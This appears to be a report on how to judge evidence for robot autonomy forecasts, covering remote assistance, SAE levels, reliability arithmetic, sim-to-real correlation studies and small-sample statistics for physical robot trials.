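# Evidence for Predictions About Robot Autonomy

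## What predictions about robot autonomy claim, and what would support them

Predictions about robot autonomy are claims about what robots will do without human control, and by when. Some forecasters think robots will soon drive anywhere, keep house or take over factory work, while others expect none of this for decades. Both groups draw on computer simulations, laboratory experiments, public demonstrations, the records of robots already at work, projected trends and expert opinion. How much this evidence proves depends on exactly what the forecaster has claimed, which is often less clear than it seems.

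### What counts as autonomy

Robot autonomy is a robot's ability to perceive, decide and act on a stated task, under stated conditions, without human control. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, uses much the same definition. Whether a robot is autonomous therefore depends on the task, the operating conditions (the places, weather and objects for which the makers tested the robot or a regulator approved it) and the help that people may give. For example, Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first, so it is not autonomous at getting around a warehouse.

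Three other arrangements can look like autonomy from outside. The most common is scripted automation. For example, a robot arm made by the Japanese manufacturer FANUC welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. No human steers it, but it follows a fixed programme and makes no decisions. Rivière and Denain's survey excludes such machines, although most industrial robots in use are of this kind.

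In teleoperation, a person steers the robot's movements from a distance. Tesla told a US senator that its remote staff can take control of one of its cars and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote driving to include monitoring the road from afar, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention, even if the person never touches a control. Teleoperation is also a common way to train robots. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The same robot can therefore do the same task under human control one week and on its own the next, and a video does not always show which.

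Remote assistance is the hardest of the three to tell from autonomy. A person at a distance answers the robot's question or gives it a high-level instruction, while the robot controls its own movements. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its service this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car asks for information when it is unsure and may reject the answer, and about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. The distinction between advice and control is not always clear, though. Some Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), although the company said this had not happened outside training. Wrong advice can also be dangerous. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which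 a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

People can also give robots physical help on site. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic about timelines, points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pays gig workers to shut car doors that passengers leave open. He contrasts this with the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, which have no remote operators. Any worker nearby can still take hold of one of these robots and redirect it. A claim of autonomy should state all such help and, ideally, the intervention rate, which is how often a person must step in per hour, mile or task. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Markey questioned refused to give him that rate for their remote staff.

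### What the standard scales measure

The usual reference for road vehicles is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, sorts driving features into six levels by what the person and the system are each supposed to do. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises. At Level 3, the system drives while a person stands ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must also bring the car to a safe stop on its own. Level 5 differs from Level 4 in having no limits on operating conditions.

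SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the roles a person and a system are expected to have under a feature's design, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. "Level 4" therefore doesn't indicate how often a car fails, or whether it serves a whole city or a single car park. SAE International also advises against using the term "autonomous".

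Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed scoring any unmanned system, on land, in water or in the air, along three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. They argued that independence alone is not enough, because a washing machine needs no human during a cycle, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous for that reason. For independence, they suggested measurable quantities such as the ratio of human intervention time to mission time. They left several environment scales undefined and thought a single combined index would probably oversimplify.

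ALFUS is unfinished, but its structure guards against mistaking easier conditions for greater autonomy. If a company halves the human help its robots need but moves them to easier streets in the same year, the robots may not have become more autonomous.

### Four claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "home robots will do the laundry by 2030". It has at least four readings, and they call for different evidence.

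On the weakest reading, the prediction is that some robot will do a load of laundry once. A single complete run with no hidden operator would confirm it. Robots have already met this standard for folding. Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding T-shirts, towels, jeans and, if someone buttons them first, shirts. The company builds robot foundation models (control programs that engineers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks). Doing a whole load also requires collecting the clothes, running the machine and putting everything away.

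A prediction that a robot will do a household's laundry every week is a claim about its success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the task by a stated criterion. Supporting that claim takes many trials in homes that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

A robot that can do a task once may be far from doing it reliably. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of robot challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots had used a key and spread peanut butter without any sense of force. But Rivière and Denain note that the robots' reliability averaged around 52% across the challenge tasks. Brooks reserves the phrase "solid demonstration"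 for something that "works again and again", so an enthusiast and a sceptic can watch the same successful run and disagree about whether it counts as a demonstration.

An even stronger reading is that many households will own or rent such a robot and use it. Evidence for this would come from data on sales, prices, hours of use and cancelled subscriptions. DYNA Robotics has folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. This is real deployment, but folding towels in commercial laundries is a much narrower task than the prediction about homes describes. Forecasters who distinguish between the readings expect them to come true years apart. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its stairs and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no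 earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

Lastly, the sentence may mean that robots will change how people live, such as by giving households more free time or reducing the number of workers in laundries. Time-use surveys and employment statistics can test this claim only when someone compares them with what would have happened without the robots. Wide deployment does not guarantee a large effect. Rivière and Denain describe an open dispute about this in factories. On one view, manufacturers have already split their work into tasks for narrow machines and thinking tasks for people, so more dexterous robots would help but change little. The opposing view is that cheaper, more general robots could reach small firms that cannot afford a custom assembly line. Measuring a robot's success rate could not settle this dispute.

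### Three inferences

Evidence about robots comes from tests of particular machines at a particular time and place. A prediction based on those tests has to infer how robots will perform in other places, how later machines will perform, and what buyers and regulators will decide. Each of these inferences needs its own support.

One inference is that a robot that succeeds in a test will also succeed in the field. This holds to the extent that the test resembled the conditions of use, or that the robot has shown transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it. In one of their examples, a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on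 that lock. The company says that some of its kitchen demonstrations took place in homes absent from the training data, but nobody had yet compared the robot's performance on a nearly full dishwasher and a nearly empty one, or on dried food and fresh food.

Forecasters also extrapolate from today's systems to later ones. Someone who expects 75% on jeans to become 99% by 2030 needs a series of measurements on a comparable task and some reason to expect the trend to continue. Sceptics extrapolate too. In 2018, Brooks predicted that robots would not physically help the elderly, or carry parcels from a van into a house, before 2028. In 2026, eighteen months early, he declared both predictions safe, arguing that at least eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. That argument is strong for the remaining eighteen months but would be much weaker for a decade, since the key and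 peanut butter tasks show that a task can go from apparently out of reach to done within months.

Showing that a robot can do a task is not enough to predict that people will adopt it. Electric cars work, but Brooks puts them at under 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, with a brief peak as buyers hurried to use expiring subsidies. He observes that outside events usually delay new technology. Price also matters. Rivière and Denain judge that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market even at around $20,000, but the Figure humanoid that folds towels in their survey costs $130,000. Slowness may matter less than it appears to, because a robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having.

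A sceptic has an easier task than an enthusiast, whose prediction needs all three inferences to hold. But "not before 2035" is also a dated claim, and it needs evidence about what will fail and for how long. Different kinds of evidence bear on different inferences. Simulation, laboratory trials and demonstrations bear mainly on the step from test to field, while trend lines and expert forecasts address the step to later systems. Records of working fleets show directly how robots perform in the field and are the best evidence about adoption, but they cover only robots that already exist.

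### The arithmetic of reliability

If a task has *k* steps and a robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps turn out, the robot finishes the whole task with probability *p*^*k*. At 95% per step, it finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
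| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To finish 20 steps nine times in ten, the robot needs about 99.5% on each.

The formula suits tasks in which one bad step ruins the rest, such as assembling a bookcase, but it can mislead for other tasks. With Physical Intelligence's figures, a basket of twelve T-shirts and four pairs of jeans would be entirely folded only 17% of the time. On average, though, only between one and two garments would need refolding, which is the more useful number. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with a 99.4% success rate. That implies about five badly folded napkins, but nobody had to intervene because a bad fold doesn't stop the robot from folding the next napkin.

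A run of trials without failure puts only an upper limit on a robot's likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials therefore show only that the robot fails less than about 1% of the time. Establishing the 99.9% success rate that some roboticists attribute to warehouse picking would take about 3,000 clean trials. Ten clean trials, a respectable number for a demonstration, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% (the rule gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials). A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n*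 to about 4.7/*n*.

Both calculations assume independence, and real robots often violate it.

Recovering from errors can make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. If a robot that succeeds at 95% of attempts at each step can notice a failure and try once more with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes a 20-step task 95% of the time instead of 36%. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that corrected misaligned earphones while putting them into their case, and a package-sorting humanoid that occasionally struggled but recovered. A retry only helps if the mistake is reversible and the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason. Cooking allows few retries because the pan stays hot while the robot tries again.

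Shared causes of failure are harder to handle because they bias the two calculations in opposite directions. If a robot works perfectly except on one day in twenty, when poor light makes it fail at every step, its success rate per step is 95%. It still completes the 20-step task on 95% of days, so the compounding formula would greatly underestimate its success. The rule of three, by contrast, sets too low a limit on the failure rate when trials share a cause of failure. Three hundred trials without a failure in one kitchen are good evidence about that kitchen, but if success depends mostly on the layout of the room, they count as a single trial for predicting performance in other kitchens. Thirty trials in each of ten kitchens might count as only ten.

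Failures in a fleet happen together when they share a cause. Brooks blames Waymo for a traffic jam that lasted hours across the north side of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, as crowds headed to the fireworks. He does not explain what went wrong, but a crowd that one car can't handle is likely to be a problem for every nearby car running the same software. Simultaneous failures may also strain the human assistants. Seventy assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, may be ample when cars run into trouble one at a time, but much less adequate when a power cut turns off a whole district's traffic lights and all the cars there need help at once.

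## Simulation as evidence of real performance

Few laboratories can run the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a 99.9% success rate on a physical robot, because someone has to put everything back in place after each attempt. A computer can run thousands of simulated attempts in parallel, so developers test many policies (the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements) in simulation first. However, a policy may perform differently on a physical robot than in simulation, a difference called the sim-to-real gap.

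Roboticists have worried about this gap for decades. A saying usually credited to Brooks holds that simulations are "doomed to succeed", because people who build a simulator leave out whatever they didn't think of, and that may be what makes the real task hard. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested this worry. They used an evolutionary algorithm to develop neural networks that steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles or towards a light. The networks evolved in simulators with no sensor noise, with as much noise as the researchers had measured on the real robot, or with twice as much. Networks evolved with the measured amount of noise behaved most similarly in simulation and on the real robot. Networks evolved without noise could come to depend on a precision that real sensors lack, while those evolved with too much could come to depend on the noise itself, so making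 a simulator harder doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to reality.

### How a simulated test works

In a physics simulator, the tester starts with three-dimensional models of the robot, the room and the objects, and gives each object physical properties such as mass and friction. The program places the objects, then draws what the robot's cameras would see. The policy receives these images, usually with a written instruction such as "put the spoon in the bowl", and outputs a movement. The physics engine works out the resulting forces and contacts, advances the scene by a fraction of a second and draws new images for the policy. This repeats until the robot succeeds or runs out of time.

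*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) divides such a simulator into two functions. The dynamics function, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), gives the next state of the scene from its state *s*ₜ and the robot's action *a*ₜ at time *t*. The appearance function, *o*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ), gives the camera image *o*ₜ from the state. Either function can be wrong. A simulated rope may be too stiff, or a simulated table may differ slightly in colour from the one in the training data.

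Because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, a short program can decide whether the robot succeeded. The criterion can be lenient. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a collection of over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes, counts picking up an object as a success if the robot lifts it by one centimetre, and opening a drawer as a success if the robot opens it by 15%.

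A learned world model replaces both functions with one neural network, which generates the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action. Nobody has to model the objects or specify their friction, because the network has learned from video how scenes usually change when a robot moves. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) further trained a general video generator on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms handling objects. To test a policy, they give the world model a real photograph of a scene from each of three cameras. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next action. Each run lasts 30 seconds.

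This method has two weaknesses that a physics simulator doesn't share. The first is that small errors accumulate, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Jeon and colleagues reduce this drift by training the network partly on its own imperfect output, so that it learns to continue from slightly wrong images. The second is that a world model doesn't record the objects' exact positions, so success can't be checked against them. Jeon and colleagues instead have GPT-4o, another AI model, score each video from 0 to 5. Objects sometimes vanish from the generated video, which would make a competent policy look like a failure, so GPT-4o also checks the wrist camera's view for such glitches and gives partial credit for progress made before they appear. This reduces the penalty for errors the policy didn't cause, but the score then partly reflects what the robot would probably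 have done rather than a task it completed.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a simulator is a good guide, researchers test the same policies in simulation and on real robots, then compare the scores. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, *r*. For real scores *x* and simulated scores *y*, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*,

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

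The correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line with any upward slope, and is around 0 when there is no linear relation. If a simulator reported half of every policy's true success rate, the correlation would still be 1.

The 2024 paper on SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, introduced a second measure, the Mean Maximum Rank Violation. When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. A pair in the right order has a violation of zero. Each policy is assigned its largest violation, and the score is the average over all policies, so zero is best. Reversing two nearly equal policies adds little to the score, while ranking a poor policy above a good one adds much more.

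Suppose a laboratory tests three policies and gets these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The correlation is high, at about 0.87, but the simulated scores rank B ahead of A. A developer who trusted them would choose the wrong policy and lose 20 percentage points of real success. The rank violation is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. The simulated scores are also too low for every policy, by 5 to 30 points, and neither measure directly penalises that.

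Three policies are also too few to establish much. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.87 would still occur by chance about one time in six. Zhang and colleagues note that the rank violation can be misleadingly low when nearly every policy fails in the simulator, because there are then few differences between policies to put in the wrong order.

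### Where simulated and real scores agree

Simulated and real results agree best when comparing policies on simple tasks with rigid objects. Kim and colleagues compared their simulated results with 752 real picking trials from RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on physical robots, and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things such as drawers and cupboards, but there were fewer real trials and the error bars were wider. Their benchmark covers only three manipulation policies from Physical Intelligence and a family of specialised ones called CAP. Scoring in the real trials also gave partial credit, unlike the one-centimetre rule in simulation. The two sets of scores can still rise together, but 60% in simulation doesn't represent the same performance as 60% in the real trials.

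Jeon and colleagues report an even higher correlation, 0.989, for their world model. They ran eight policies from the starting photographs of RoboArena trials, generated 4,186 videos and compared the scores with RoboArena's leaderboard. This took about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Even allowing for the small number of policies, a standard calculation puts the correlation between about 0.94 and 0.998. This is strong evidence that a world model can rank existing policies. However, the model learned from recordings of the same type of robot set-up that RoboArena uses, so the result doesn't show that it could rank policies on a different robot.

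Soft objects are harder to simulate because they can bend in many ways. Zhang and colleagues scanned the workspace with a phone and filmed a person handling each object. They modeled each object as a mesh of masses and springs, and adjusted the springs until the simulated object moved as it did in the film. They then tested four types of policy, at different stages of training, on packing a plush sloth into a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a rigid T-shaped block to a target. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.94 for the sloth, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block. With IsaacLab, a standard simulator, it was only 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block, and the simulation of the sloth was too unstable to test.

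Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of their simulator to see which mattered. Removing colour correction lowered the correlation for pushing the block from 0.92 to 0.53, while removing the adjusted physics barely changed it. For the plush toy, the physics mattered more. A simulator's builders therefore can't know in advance which inaccuracy will matter, because that depends on the task and on what the policy has learned to rely on.

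High correlations are easier to get in these studies because the policies they compare vary widely in quality. Zhang and colleagues included half-trained versions of each policy, and RoboArena's leaderboard includes weak policies as well as strong ones. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to distinguish a policy that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds. The differences that matter for a forecast, such as between success rates of 95% and 99%, are much smaller. Real trials may not detect these differences either. Zhang and colleagues gave each version of a policy between 16 and 27 real trials per task, and ten successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate from 27% to 73%.

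### Where agreement breaks down

Simulation can be a weaker guide to real performance on tasks that need precise control. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's own simulator, so outside laboratories would need to confirm its results. The company trained one policy only on real data, then compared its real and simulated scores on eight tasks. Unlike the correlations above, which compare policies, this one compares tasks, so it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are harder for a given policy. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit into a basket, the correlation between success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precise control reduced it to 0.74. The company emphasises a correlation of 0.84, which is for partial progress rather than success.

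Individual runs show why. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The simulated robot was much clumsier, but it could usually succeed by retrying. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in the run the company examined and struggled similarly in nearly every run. Retrying couldn't help with putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, because after a failed attempt the legs might fold and leave the policy in a situation it had never seen. The policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. A sceptic who cited the simulated result as proof that robots can't handle glasses would have been wrong.

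Simulations can also overstate a system's real-world performance by pausing while it makes decisions. X Square Robot let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control simulated robot arms under unfamiliar conditions. The model succeeded in 36% of trials, slightly more than the 34% for X Square Robot's best robot policy. However, it took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulator paused each time. In a real kitchen, a rolling cup would keep moving. X Square Robot acknowledges that the result doesn't show how well the model could control a robot in real time.

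A simulator that agrees with reality in one study may not do so in the next. SIMPLER's simulated rankings originally matched real ones, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out. In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with real robots, using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action, a type of policy that takes images and written instructions.) The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials and changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects themselves. They found these correlations between simulated and real success:

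| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

VLA-Arena predicted real performance almost perfectly under changes of wording but was nearly useless under changes of appearance. Agreement between simulation and reality therefore depends on the policies, tasks and conditions as well as the simulator. The individual figures are also very uncertain. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.99. For each policy and type of change, the real success rate comes from only about 45 trials, five on each of nine tasks, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

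The same study improved agreement between simulated and real results by giving each policy a little practice in the simulator before testing, because policies trained on real images may do badly there just because it looks unfamiliar. With REALM, this raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and cut the rank violation from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies began to fit the simulator itself, and their weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less closely than with no practice. The researchers compared these amounts on the same policies and tasks, so ten may not be best for others.

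### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Even a high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't give a robot's real success rate. Badithela and colleagues show how to estimate that rate by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the real trials to measure how wrong the simulator is on average.

The tester draws a large number of scenes at random from the conditions of interest and simulates all of them. In a random subset, the tester also runs the real robot. If *F* is a simulated score and *Y* a real one, a simple version of the estimate is

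estimated real success = average of *F* over the many simulations + average of (*Y* − *F*) over the paired trials.

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 50% of 1,000 scenes. In the 50 scenes that the tester also ran on a real robot, it succeeded 48% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. The simulator therefore underestimates the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62%. The corrected estimate can be good even if the simulator is badly biased, because the paired trials measure the bias. Badithela and colleagues then calculate a confidence interval that remains valid for small samples.

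The method only saves work if the simulator predicts which scenes are hard. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the variance of *Y* − *F*, which is

Var(*Y*) + Var(*F*) − 2*r* · SD(*Y*) · SD(*F*).

If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this variance is smaller than Var(*Y*) only when *r* is above 0.5. When *r* is below 0.5, the tester would do better to use the real trials alone.

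In one experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other toy kitchen objects. The team tested 60 objects in simulation and on the real robot, with five real attempts at each, and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to get the same improvement with real objects alone. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the method saved just over 20%. When the team left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the savings vanished, because the robot did well from the remaining positions and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures.

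This gain is useful but modest, because even 50,000 simulations could not reduce the uncertainty below the level set by the 60 paired trials. The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated scenes come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had to approximate this, since no large library of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They treated about 120 mostly toy kitchen items as representative and took the extra simulated objects from a different collection. The resulting interval does not apply to objects unlike the ones they used, such as wet crockery.

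### What the household benchmarks measure

Much public discussion of robots relies on simulated scores that nobody has compared with real performance. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports a success rate of 89.4% on a benchmark called RLBench and 12.4% on another, BEHAVIOR-1K, when counting only fully completed tasks. Both benchmarks are simulations, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the difference between performance in the laboratory and in the home.

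RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K differ in what the simulated robot has to do. An RLBench task is typically a short job for an arm fixed to a table. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot moves between rooms and has to finish a long household chore. According to Kim and colleagues, RLBench has 100 tasks in a single scene with 28 objects, while BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities in 50 scenes with over 9,000 objects.

Task length alone could account for a difference this large. A robot with an 89.4% chance of success at each independent step would finish a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. The two scores come from different policies and tasks, so this doesn't explain the actual results, but it shows that they needn't reflect very different levels of skill.

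The 12.4% figure appears to come from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which used 50 of the 1,000 activities and a simulated wheeled robot with two arms. The winning entry scored about 26% with partial credit. The result covers one program controlling a simulated robot on those 50 activities, so press reports that "humanoid robots fail 88% of household tasks" are misleading.

We also cannot assume that a physical robot would do about as well. X Square Robot observes that BEHAVIOR-1K does not tie its scores to real performance. The same policy could do worse on a real robot, because real homes contain things the simulator leaves out, or better, as with the glasses. The benchmark is still useful for comparing policies under identical conditions, and a rise from 12% to 60% would be a genuine advance in simulated chores.

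### Rare and dangerous events

Simulation lets testers create dangerous situations as often as they like, which real trials can't do. Serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet of driverless cars encounters few of them, and nobody can stage them with real pedestrians.

One approach is to reconstruct real crashes. In 2021, Waymo's researchers published a study of 72 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where its cars operated. They worked out each vehicle's path, replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car and reran the crash. In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle whose driver had set off the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39, it replaced the other vehicle. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made 10% less severe. It made no difference in the remaining 8% because another vehicle hit it from behind.

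These results are good evidence that the software would not repeat many fatal human mistakes, such as speeding or running a red light. They are weaker evidence about how other people would have reacted, since a car that brakes earlier may change what everyone around it does. More importantly, the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had. Driverless cars may avoid all of those and still have other kinds of crashes, such as ones caused by a remote assistant's bad advice, which no reconstruction of old crashes would include.

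To estimate an overall crash rate, engineers need to know how often each dangerous situation arises and how the car handles it. They can use importance sampling, which simulates rare situations far more often than they occur and then reduces their weight to match. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 trips, and the simulated car hits the child in 2% of such cases. The estimated risk is then one collision in five million trips. If children actually run out three times as often, the true risk is three times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. According to Badithela and colleagues, real-world testing remains the standard for self-driving because the real mix of situations is difficult to reproduce and errors in reproducing it bias any guarantee.

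Good agreement between simulated and real scores therefore supports a limited conclusion. If a simulator has ranked a range of policies correctly on a set of tasks, a developer can reasonably use it to choose between similar policies on similar tasks. A claim that a robot will work 99% of the time still requires tests on real hardware, though simulation can reduce the number of trials. Even a perfect score in today's simulators would be incomplete evidence about homes in 2030, because it would not cover anything the simulators' builders did not think to model. Any paired trials the builders ran would reveal what was missing only if the real scenes happened to include it.

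## Laboratory experiments with physical robots

Simulators leave things out, so developers eventually have to test their robots on hardware. In a typical laboratory trial, a person arranges the objects, starts the policy, watches until the robot finishes or runs out of time, records the result and puts everything back. The resulting success rate depends on where the objects started, what counted as success, who scored the trials and how many times the robot tried. Robotics papers often omit these details, according to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed reporting practices that several later experiments have followed.

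### How a physical trial is run

Experimenters first have to define success. Three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate while lowering the cup, put it on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends writing down a criterion beforehand that settles such cases. For example, the criterion could require the robot to pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back without tipping it over. One person should write the criterion and another should apply it, because a fresh reader is more likely to notice an ambiguity.

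The starting arrangement can affect a robot's success rate more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for folding a T-shirt, running each five times from each of five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its trials and policy B in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so policy A succeeded in all 15 of those trials but only 3 of the other 10. A tester could therefore have reported a success rate of 30% or 100% for policy A, depending on which arrangements they used.

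After a reorganisation of the laboratory, the team tested policy A again from four of the same arrangements. It failed all eight trials, although it had earlier succeeded in 13 out of 20. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400, so something that mattered to the policy had almost certainly changed. The researchers noticed because they had a record of the arrangements. The result is discouraging for the use of such robots in ordinary homes, because people often rearrange their homes.

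To compare policies fairly, testers can lay a photograph of the desired scene over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match. They should alternate the policies within a session so each gets the same daylight. The person keeping score shouldn't know which policy is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against using the people who recorded the training demonstrations as testers, because those people know how to set up a scene so the robot does well.

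A robot can have a low success rate even if it completes most of a task. One of the team's policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in just 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Nearly all its failures came when it tried to lift the flipped pancake. Fixing that step might have turned a very poor policy into a good one. The researchers therefore ask testers to answer yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task and to describe the failures in words.

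### What small samples can show

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of robots that handle objects often run only 10 to 60 physical trials. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the robot would succeed in 18 or more trials only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the robot would succeed in 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that fails nearly a third of the time and with one that fails about 1% of the time.

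A comparison of two policies is even less certain than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14, the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap at least that large would appear in about one experiment in six even if both policies really succeeded 80% of the time. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more trials. A laboratory needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level.

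An ordinary significance test assumes a fixed number of trials, so it is invalid if researchers save time by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once one policy seems better. If they check at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly find a difference between equally good policies about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Sequential tests solve this problem by making the evidence threshold valid at every stopping point. Snyder and colleagues' version, called N-SCORE, keeps a running total *X* that starts at 1. After the *n*th pair of trials, it updates the total to

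*X*ₙ = *X*ₙ₋₁ · [1 + *ξ* · (*r*₁ − *r*₀)],

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1. The number *ξ*, also between 0 and 1, is like the fraction of a gambler's money staked on the new policy. The program may adjust the stake as it goes, but only on the basis of earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable on average, and a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore check the total after every pair, stop when it reaches 20, and still limit the risk of a false positive to 5%.

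If the stake is fixed at one half and success scores 1 and failure 0, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5. A pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves the total, and any other pair leaves it unchanged. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss bring the total to 25.6, which ends the test. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins to end it.

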